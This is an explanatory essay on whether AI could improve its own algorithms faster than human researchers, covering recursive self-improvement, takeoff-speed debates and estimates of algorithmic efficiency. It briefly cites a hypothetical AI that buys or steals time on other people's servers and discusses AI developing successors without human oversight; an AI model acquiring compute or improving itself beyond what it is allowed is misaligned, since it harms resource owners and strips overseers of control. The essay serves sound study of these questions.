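# Could an AI Improve Its Own Algorithms Faster Than Humans Improve Machine Learning?

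## What it means for an AI to improve its own algorithms

In machine learning, programs get their abilities from examples instead of hand-written rules. Machine learning research is the search for better ways to make such programs. People did nearly all of this research until a few years ago, but AI systems now do a growing share. An AI that improved its own algorithms would be doing this research on itself, and each improvement might make it better at finding the next. Since the 1960s, people have asked whether AI would then advance far faster than it ever has under human researchers. One answer is that the AI would face much the same problems as human researchers, so its progress would be fast but still take time. Whether that is right depends partly on the meaning of "faster", which people use in several different senses.

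### How an AI system is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers write a training procedure, not the weights themselves. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures the network's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The result is an enormous table of numbers that a programmer can't read or edit line by line like ordinary software.

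Before training starts, developers choose an architecture, the plan by which the units connect. Most leading models use the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the parts of an input that bear on each other, such as the words that settle what another word means. Developers also gather text and other material from across the internet and remove duplicates and unwanted content. The network then goes through pretraining, in which it processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers track its success through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer,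 points out that loss describes only the pretrained model and doesn't account for later training.

That later training, or post-training, turns the raw model into a useful one. Developers may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure rewards good results. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so this training needs little human grading. Developers have also trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This takes more computing power each time somebody uses the model, but it helps the model solve harder problems.

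The last part is the ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. It gives the model tools, a memory and perhaps a web browser, and it lets the model work through a long task with little supervision. A model set up this way is called an agent.

In this field, "algorithms" means nearly everything in that recipe except the amount of computing power: the architecture, the training procedure, the reinforcement learning methods, and the scaffolding. It doesn't include the weights, which the recipe produces. Data is harder to classify. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, counts better data as part of "algorithmic progress" and suspects that it accounts for most of the gains, which would make the term something of a misnomer. The term is still used, and "software progress" means the same thing. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network,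 to transformers was algorithmic progress, and so is a better filter for training text.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of finding such improvements into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. An AI would have to do both to replace the people who do this work now.

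### Algorithms, compute and effective compute

A company can also get a better model without any new ideas, by buying more chips and training a bigger network for longer. "Compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of arithmetic operations it carries out. More compute and better algorithms both make a model more capable, so researchers need a way to separate their contributions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that compute falls by half, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date.

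Suppose last year's methods needed 1,000 units of compute to train a model to a certain test score, and this year's methods need 250. Efficiency has risen fourfold. A lab that spends 1,000 units this year gets a model that would have cost 4,000 units with the old methods, so its effective compute is 4,000. If the lab also triples its spending, to 3,000 units, its effective compute comes to 12,000. That is twelve times last year's figure, a factor of four from ideas and a factor of three from hardware. And because the cost of the fixed score fell by half twice in twelve months, the efficiency doubling time was six months. (Published estimates of the real rate are very uncertain but mostly come out at several-fold a year.)

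The measure assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a huge one, which Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt. Some methods save a far larger proportion at large scale. The size of their "algorithmic" gain depends on how much hardware one already has, so progress can't be cleanly split into four times three.

The distinction between compute and algorithms matters a great deal for self-improvement. More compute requires chip factories and power stations, which take years to build however clever the designer is. Better algorithms require thought and some experiments, and an AI might supply large amounts of that thought on existing machines. Much of the recent debate is therefore about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone while hardware stays fixed.

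### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than any of these methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

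Good guessed correctly that artificial neural networks would play a large part, but he had in mind whole machines, including their hardware, and imagined one improving itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He also gave no rate of improvement. His premises support the claim that the first machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. They don't establish how much better each machine would be or how long each would take to design. If each step is smaller or slower than the last, the chain can go on indefinitely without an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection directly, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

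Good's repeated step is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s and may have coined it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that he used it to describe a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. The meaning has since broadened. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham find that everybody uses the term to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. People disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

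Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any amount of AI contribution to improving AI. Whitfill and Cunningham put the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong in this group. Ord (2026) also says at the outset of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the term covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is not new. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and include a faster method of matrix multiplication from 2022.

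Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark instead use it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and in June 2026 they wrote that "we are not there yet". Clark's own usage varies, though. In his newsletter the same month, he called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies merely speeds up and compounds.

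Strong feedback and full autonomy can each occur without the other. In a laboratory run entirely by AI researchers, progress would not accelerate if new ideas got harder to find exactly as fast as the researchers got better at finding them. Progress would accelerate in a laboratory where people still chose every research direction, provided each new model multiplied what a person could get done by more than the previous model did. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term in their models and use "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when the growth rate of the technology rises as the technology improves, with human labour and training compute held constant.

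The choice of definition has practical consequences. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The last three words matter because, in the broad sense, companies including his own already practise recursive self-improvement under human oversight. The broad sense is also more useful for comparing AI with human researchers, since it leaves the strength of the feedback as an open question.

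The word "self" is also used loosely. An agent could rewrite the code around it, such as the scaffolding that handles its memory, and work better without any change to its weights. It could retrain itself by setting itself new practice problems and adjusting its existing weights. Or it could design a different model and train it from scratch, which would produce a better successor but leave the original system unchanged. Yudkowsky's seed AI suggests a program editing itself, while Favaro and Clark write about successors. Ord includes both. The question of whether an AI could outpace human researchers also covers both, since researchers do all of these things to AI systems today. The routes differ mainly in how long each round of improvement takes. A change to scaffolding may take minutes, while a full pretraining run takes weeks or months.

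### Three meanings of "faster than humans"

Suppose human researchers double algorithmic efficiency every twelve months, then AI takes over and achieves its first doubling in six months. Progress from there could go at least three ways.

The pace might simply stay there, with every later doubling also taking six months. This is ordinary exponential growth, at twice the human rate.

The pace might instead keep rising. Suppose each doubling takes six months divided by its number in the sequence, so the first takes six months, the second three, the third two, and the fourth one and a half. Growth is then super-exponential, but the intervals shrink slowly enough that their sum has no upper limit, so efficiency remains finite at any future date.

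Each doubling might instead take half as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the second would take three and the third one and a half, and the total would stay below twelve months however many intervals were added. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit within the first year. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

| Efficiency reached | Humans | AI, steady pace | AI, rising pace | AI, infinite by month 12 |
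|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 24 months | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 8 times | 36 months | 18 months | 11 months | 10.5 months |
| about 1,000 times | 10 years | 5 years | 17.6 months | just under 12 months |
| about 1 million times | 20 years | 10 years | 21.6 months | just under 12 months |

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call the two accelerating cases "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and in Type II, output becomes infinite by a definite date. The term "intelligence explosion" is less settled. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while other writers apply it to any runaway acceleration. Ord doubts that anyone in the field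 expects an actual infinity. The model must stop describing the real process by the time it predicts one, because some limit that the equation left out prevents it.

An AI that starts out faster than humans could still fall behind. If each doubling took 50% longer than the one before, the first four would take 6, 9, 13.5 and about 20 months. That adds up to almost 49 months, while humans at their old steady pace of one doubling every 12 months would take 48.

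These cases are hard to tell apart from the early doublings alone. All three AI columns in the table show six months at the first doubling. At the second, the columns with and without a singularity still match exactly, and at the third they differ by about two weeks. By then efficiency has grown eightfold, and even an observer who had timed every doubling to the day would need an argument about what drives the pace, and what could limit it, to predict which column later progress would follow.

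## The argument that self-improvement is as hard as machine learning research

People have been trying to improve machine learning algorithms for decades, and an AI that set out to improve its own would be joining them in the same work. Their progress has been fast, but it has also taken thousands of researchers and a great many experiments. That suggests an argument about how fast the AI could go:

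1. An AI's algorithms are products of machine learning research.
2. Improving them is the same research problem whoever does it.
3. The human record shows how hard that problem is.
4. So an AI with the research ability of a human would start from the human pace, and would gain only what its numbers, speed and skill add.

The conclusion still allows for fast progress, since a million copies of a good researcher, each thinking faster than any person, could speed up the research a lot. But according to the argument, the AI gains nothing extra from working on itself, so improving a rival company's model of the same design would be exactly as hard.

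### Editing code and editing brains

An AI might have a much easier time improving itself than people have had, because programs can be rewritten in an afternoon and nobody can rewrite a brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the brain to "spaghetti code" with no documentation, running on tiny filaments that take great medical ingenuity even to read. He thought a deliberately designed digital mind would probably be easier to improve, though he allowed that people could dispute this.

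The researcher Max Daniel has replied that this sort of reasoning mistakes why code is easy to edit. Physically, he points out, rearranging matter on a hard disk isn't obviously easier than rearranging it in a brain. Code is easy to edit because programmers have built layers of abstraction, such as programming languages, between the hardware and their own way of thinking. He suspects they could build those layers only because the programs were so much simpler than the minds of the people editing them. An advanced AI would be trying to edit something as complicated as itself. It might know exactly how developers had trained it and still not know how to change one habit of thought, just as people know a fair amount about genes and education but can't make specific changes to an adult brain. (Daniel also wondered whether anybody had ever made the argument he was rebutting, at least in so simple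 a form.)

In the discussion that followed, other people pointed out advantages that AI would keep however complicated it became. Developers can copy a model exactly, change a different setting in each copy and see which does best, all in far less time than it takes to raise a child. Daniel agreed that quick feedback mattered. But he thought copying minds would be more like a sudden population explosion than self-improvement, and he warned that some tasks might still depend on slow feedback from the real world.

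Human researchers already have these advantages, though. When engineers at an AI company try fifty variations of a training procedure, they rely on software being easy to copy and change, and the pace of AI progress so far includes that benefit. The ease of editing code therefore helps explain why AI has improved faster than human brains have, but it's no reason to think that an AI would improve AI faster than people do. To do that, the AI would need some insight into its own workings that human researchers lack. Just as having a brain doesn't teach a person neuroscience, running on a set of weights doesn't give an AI that insight.

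The argument leaves out that an AI could also become more capable by getting more compute. Yudkowsky imagined one that buys or steals time on other people's servers, which the difficulty of machine learning research wouldn't limit.

### The same problem on a different schedule

Two teams can take very different amounts of time to solve the same problem. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a conversation he had with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about Moore's Law, the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every eighteen months. Kurzweil had a chart that extended the trend at its usual pace until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether the old pace still made sense once minds like that existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going.

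Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. Chips had improved at that rate because engineers with certain abilities were working on problems of a certain difficulty, and faster engineers would solve the same problems sooner. He imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, which would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He thought it would be odd if they still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of hardware.

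Likewise, the claim that AI would face "the same problem" as human researchers in machine learning is about difficulty, and nobody can convert it into a number of months without knowing who is doing the research. Anyone who assumes that efficiency will keep doubling at the pace set by human researchers once AI runs the research is repeating Kurzweil's mistake.

Yudkowsky also tried the opposite extrapolation, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes 18 months, speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe those figures, because physical limits would prevent this, but he thought they pointed in the right direction. He argued that the pace would pick up unless chips became much harder to design just as AI started designing them, which would be a strange coincidence. This argument is too quick, because chips were already getting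 harder to design. As he notes, Intel kept the trend going only by putting exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation. Whether the pace would pick up depends on whether faster researchers would more than make up for that growing difficulty.

Difficulty may also depend on the researcher, because ideas that are hard for one to find may be easy for another. A researcher who could read and understand the entire internet might see connections that no person or team had been in a position to see, and for a while might find plenty of easy ideas where everyone else had found only hard ones. Past human difficulty would be a poor guide to their first year of work. After that, the easy ideas might run out and the usual difficulty return. But if every new model could find connections that the last one couldn't, each might find more easy ideas.

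AI and human researchers already seem to find different things hard. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. "An AI with the research ability of a human" is therefore a simplification, since a real system would overtake people at some parts of the job well before others.

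### What the human record leaves out

Over the history of technology, the number of researchers and the quality of their tools have changed enormously, but the design of their brains has hardly changed. This is central to Yudkowsky's objection to predicting AI's future from human history. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in more people and better equipment, but they could never reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An economist who fits a curve to that history therefore learns what society gains by adding researchers, but almost nothing about what it would gain by improving their brains.

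Yudkowsky expected the returns to improvement to be much larger. He thought that, for a given amount of computing power, faster or larger minds would outperform a greater number of minds, and better-designed minds would outperform both. His case for speed is that a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten years, because some steps have to wait for others. A fast processor can also imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but slow processors can't always imitate a fast one. His case for better design is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

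There is no historical data on better brains, so he turned to evolution. If each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more effort than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It took nowhere near ten times as long. Brains also grew as they became more efficient, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy.

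Human evolution is reasonable evidence against the idea that increasing intelligence always brings sharply diminishing returns. It's weak evidence about how fast an AI could improve, because it comes from a single lineage in which brain size, brain design and culture all changed together. Yudkowsky concedes that the growth of human brains gives very little quantitative information about the returns to larger brains. Natural selection is also very different from machine learning research.

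The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since late 2008, when they held a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book published in 2013, collects the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for a large and almost immediate increase in an AI's ability.) Hanson preferred the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past events instead of from a theory about the case at hand. He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, brought by animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimated from their timing and size that the economy would double every week to every month after the next jump.

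Hanson expected rapid change to come from software copies of human brains, which companies could produce as fast as they could buy computers. He could analyse that case because economists already know a lot about human workers. He distrusted arguments built on new concepts that nobody had tested on familiar problems, and wrote that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories and abstractions.

After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, Hanson said that leaving better minds out of his own model didn't mean he thought their effect was negligible, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but replied that this omission predictably biased the forecast towards too little growth.

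Yudkowsky seems right about the direction, and Hanson was right that nobody had a sound way to estimate the size. But the human record isn't a safe minimum for an AI, because human researchers had rapidly growing compute, which an AI confined to existing hardware would lack.

AI hasn't developed the way either man expected. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed in order to generalise, and how well they improved with more compute. He can now imagine systems reaching interesting levels above human ability without the self-improvement he once thought they'd need.

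### The pace at the moment of handover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress will at first continue at about the rate people had been achieving just before, because if AI could have gone much faster, it would have taken over sooner.

Suppose human researchers double algorithmic efficiency every twelve months. An early AI working alone might need ten years for one doubling, a later one five years, and the next one two years. People still do most of the work during this period because they're faster. The AI catches up when it, too, needs twelve months. An AI that needed only one month would have had predecessors that needed six months and twelve, and one of them would already have taken over most of the work. If the contributions of people and AI add together, progress when the AI catches up is twice as fast as with people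 alone.

Christiano thinks something similar happened in human evolution, and that cultural change took over from biological change when the two were about equally fast, but Yudkowsky disagrees.

The argument is nearly true by definition if AI research ability rises smoothly. If one model needed ten years per doubling and its successor needed one month, no model would match a human pace of twelve months. By the time AI takes over the research, people will have been using AI tools for years, so the human pace it matches could be well above the historical one. If those tools had already tripled the speed of research, the doubling time at the handover would be four months instead of twelve. The argument also gives only the starting pace, and progress could speed up or slow down from there.

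The main dispute is over whether AI progress will be smooth. Christiano made the case for smooth progress in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander 2022) summarises the debate. Christiano predicts that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that whenever somebody can build a powerful technology, somebody could have built a slightly worse but still very useful version a little earlier. AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should therefore come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff roughly a one in three chance.

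Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly. In a nuclear pile, neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows on its own. A tiny change in the pile can therefore make a huge difference, and by analogy, he said, the mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

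Alexander found the analogy confusing because research has no obvious equivalent of losing neutrons. An AI keeps the discoveries it makes, so any AI that can go on making them is already past the threshold in some sense. That seems a good objection. Research does have a different threshold, where each improvement starts to bring the next one sooner, but just above it the intervals between improvements shrink only slightly each time.

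Yudkowsky's other main example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so some simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. AI companies want their products to be useful, so they would make such changes as soon as they found them. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but most companies don't forget to do so. He was persuaded that the chimpanzee example shouldn't count for much.

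The underlying disagreement is about whether an almost complete AI researcher would be almost as useful as a complete one. A steam engine that is complete except for one vital valve doesn't run at all. But the first working steam engines were weak and inefficient, and people used them to pump water for about a century before one pulled a train. Alexander thought partial research ability was more like those early engines. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so there must be levels of ability that suffice for two thirds of the job.

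AI has since reached something like the interns' level. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The long intermediate stage favours Christiano's view, but the speed of that rise shows that gradual progress can still be fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compares gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a terrible place to ski. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who is usually counted among the gradualists. Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

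### A researcher better than any human

Even after a smooth handover at the human pace, the AI would keep improving, and it might eventually be a better researcher than any person has ever been. The usual models treat a more capable AI as if it were a larger team of ordinary researchers, because the human record shows roughly what larger teams achieve. But Chan and colleagues point out that there may be no number of mediocre researchers who can replace one genius, in which case the models understate what a more capable AI would add.

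Modellers can partly avoid the problem by taking small steps. Suppose a researcher one step above average is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps multiply the pace by about 11 and, on paper, equal 729 average researchers. The calculation assumes that each step is worth the same as the one before, but it doesn't require that a real team of 729 average researchers could have the ideas that one person six steps up would have.

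Data on human researchers can support the first few steps, but nobody has data for the steps beyond the best human. Each of those steps might be worth more than the last, because the AI would reach ideas that nobody had been able to reach before. Each might instead be worth less, if the AI spent more and more of its time waiting for experiments to finish. So a cleverer researcher doesn't break the analogy when the AI takes over, but the human record becomes a steadily worse guide afterwards.

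AI has already done some research of its own. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. They also cite an automated pipeline that proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

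These results are evidence that AI can supply ideas as well as labour. They don't show whether it succeeds by thinking better or by thinking much more, and the analogy with human research is consistent with both.

How much a field would speed up with better ideas also depends on how much time and money it takes to test them. Mathematics needs few expensive experiments, because a mathematician can test an idea by trying to prove it, and a computer can check the finished proof with little computation. A researcher with a new idea for training neural networks has to train some to find out whether it works, and what works in a small network may fail in a large one. An AI could be far better than people at having ideas about machine learning and still have to wait for the same training runs.

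### How AI researchers divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 cited a technical constraint as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute, and five mentioned limits on data.

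The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at the leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. The split wasn't perfect. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he considered an enormous search through the possible settings of a model and its training. One researcher at an AI company objected to the idea that self-improvement would start suddenly, because it looked much more gradual to him.

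Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Believers may also be more likely to join those companies. It's hard to know how much of the division comes from better information and how much from these pressures. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random.

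Fifteen of the researchers, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove groundbreaking. This is especially hard in machine learning, where testing an idea can take a large experiment.

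Chan and colleagues published a paper on the question in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. They conclude from "preliminary evidence" that one is possible through software alone, but don't give a probability. They judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research weren't yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

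They consider four things that could prevent an explosion, and the evidence on each is thin. The limited data on diminishing returns suggest that an explosion could still happen. The evidence is mixed on whether experiments would run short of compute, and a shortage of data could matter more in some fields than in others. They have only indirect evidence that fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for tasks that prove hard to automate. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that last three months or more, would delay progress.

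Their main calculation is a version of the argument from human research. They take an equation that economists use for research by people, estimate its terms from the history of AI research, and then assume that AI systems do the work. With their central estimates, and with no other bottleneck, progress speeds up after full automation. So someone could accept that self-improvement is exactly as hard as machine learning research has been and still expect an intelligence explosion.

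## How fast humans have improved machine learning algorithms

Judging whether AI improves algorithms faster than humans did requires knowing how fast humans improved them. The relevant period ends at about the end of 2025, because AI systems began doing a substantial share of the research after that. Estimates for language models in this period differ a lot, partly because the data are poor and partly because people have used the same term for different quantities.

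### Fixing the result and measuring the cost

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a fixed level of performance on a test and track the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each year. The time this amount takes to halve is the efficiency doubling time.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. As their target, they chose the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch using public code and counted the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the operations needed for one image by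 the number of images in one pass through the collection and the number of passes.

GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. By 2018 ShuffleNet needed 25 times less, and in 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less. Efficiency had doubled about five and a half times in seven years, or once every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period. GoogLeNet needed an eleventh as many passes through the pictures as AlexNet, though each pass took more than twice as much computation. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the computation for each.

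Small choices affected even this result. AlexNet's accuracy had almost stopped rising after 62 of its 90 training passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's creators had stopped there. They also made the later networks' training adjustments shrink more smoothly over time. This often made those networks look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

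The choice of target mattered less than feared. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" repeated the measurement for a more accurate network from 2015 and found a tenfold saving in compute over four years, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. Efficiency improved much faster on other tasks. In translation, the transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a doubling every six months. A second translation comparison, covering a single year, gave a doubling time of four months. The doubling time was also four months for the board game Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota 2.

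The Dota figure shows how rates measured over short periods can mislead. It comes from one OpenAI team that trained a second version of its own system two months after the first, using a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be about 25,000 times. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota rates came mostly from single groups over short periods and shouldn't count as the pace of a whole field.

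### Most algorithms improve much more slowly

Machine learning might be unusual, since people tend to measure progress where it has occurred. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an early survey of areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation, found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace thought the estimates were probably optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract more attention and better record-keeping.

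Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by starting from textbooks. They listed every problem that the writers of 57 textbooks considered important, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points. This gave 113 "families" of algorithms, each made up of the known ways to solve one problem exactly. They then searched more than 1,100 research papers for the dates of improvements. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

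Just under half of the algorithm families had barely improved, even for very large problems. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a practical method had replaced an impractically slow one. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about twelve years, five years and just under three years.

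Progress also came in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had fewer than two improvements after its first algorithm. For example, arranging a search tree to make look-ups as quick as possible was impractical until two discoveries in 1971 made it nearly as fast as reading through the data. Nobody has improved on the exact method since. Some families may have stopped improving because their algorithms were already the best possible.

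So an AI assigned a random problem from a computer science textbook might find nothing to improve. Machine learning algorithms have improved at a rate near the fast end of the range. Nobody has shown that current methods are close to the best possible, but people also invested heavily in the field because it was advancing. Its past rate of improvement is a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast AI could improve machine learning, but a poor one for algorithms in general.

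### Fitting one equation to many models

The fixed-target method discards most of the data because it uses only models near the chosen level. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a single equation to many image models. They estimated that effective compute doubled about every nine months. They suspected that Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. But their 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, so the two results don't really conflict.

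*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to text. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia passages or on an older collection called Penn Treebank. The score was perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss.

They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

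L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited network size and limited data, and they shrink as N and D grow. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from real models.

This equation doesn't account for better algorithms, so Ho and colleagues extended it. They assumed that each year's improvements make a network perform as if it had more weights and more training data, each by a fixed percentage. A 2020 model with a billion weights might then perform like a 2015 model with several billion. They chose the two percentages that best fit all the models together. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

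In the central estimates, effective data grew at a continuous rate of about 90% a year and effective size at about 6%. The combined rate of 96% gives a doubling time of a little under nine months. The published estimate, which comes from repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The estimated split between data and size is very unreliable, though. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Resamples with a high value for one have a low value for the other, so only their sum is reasonably stable.

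The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten versions that best predicted results for models left out of the fit gave a similar doubling time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. On the same data, the simple fixed-target method gave a doubling time of 5.9 months for models matching GPT-2, 6.9 months for a larger model called Gopher and 14.9 months for one called Megatron-LM. The researchers preferred the equation partly because the fixed-target result changed by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target.

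"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that switching to the transformer was worth about as much as multiplying compute by seven, or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. This estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Over the nine years from 2014, the overall trend implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000, but nobody has directly observed a saving that large. Observing it would have required training a 2014 design on an enormous amount of compute, which no one had a reason to do.

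This 2024 study became the standard source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites it for a figure of roughly two- to sixfold improvement a year, which matches the study's interval when converted to an annual rate. But the study includes models only through 2023, before reasoning models existed, and covers only pretraining.

### Putting different tests on one scale

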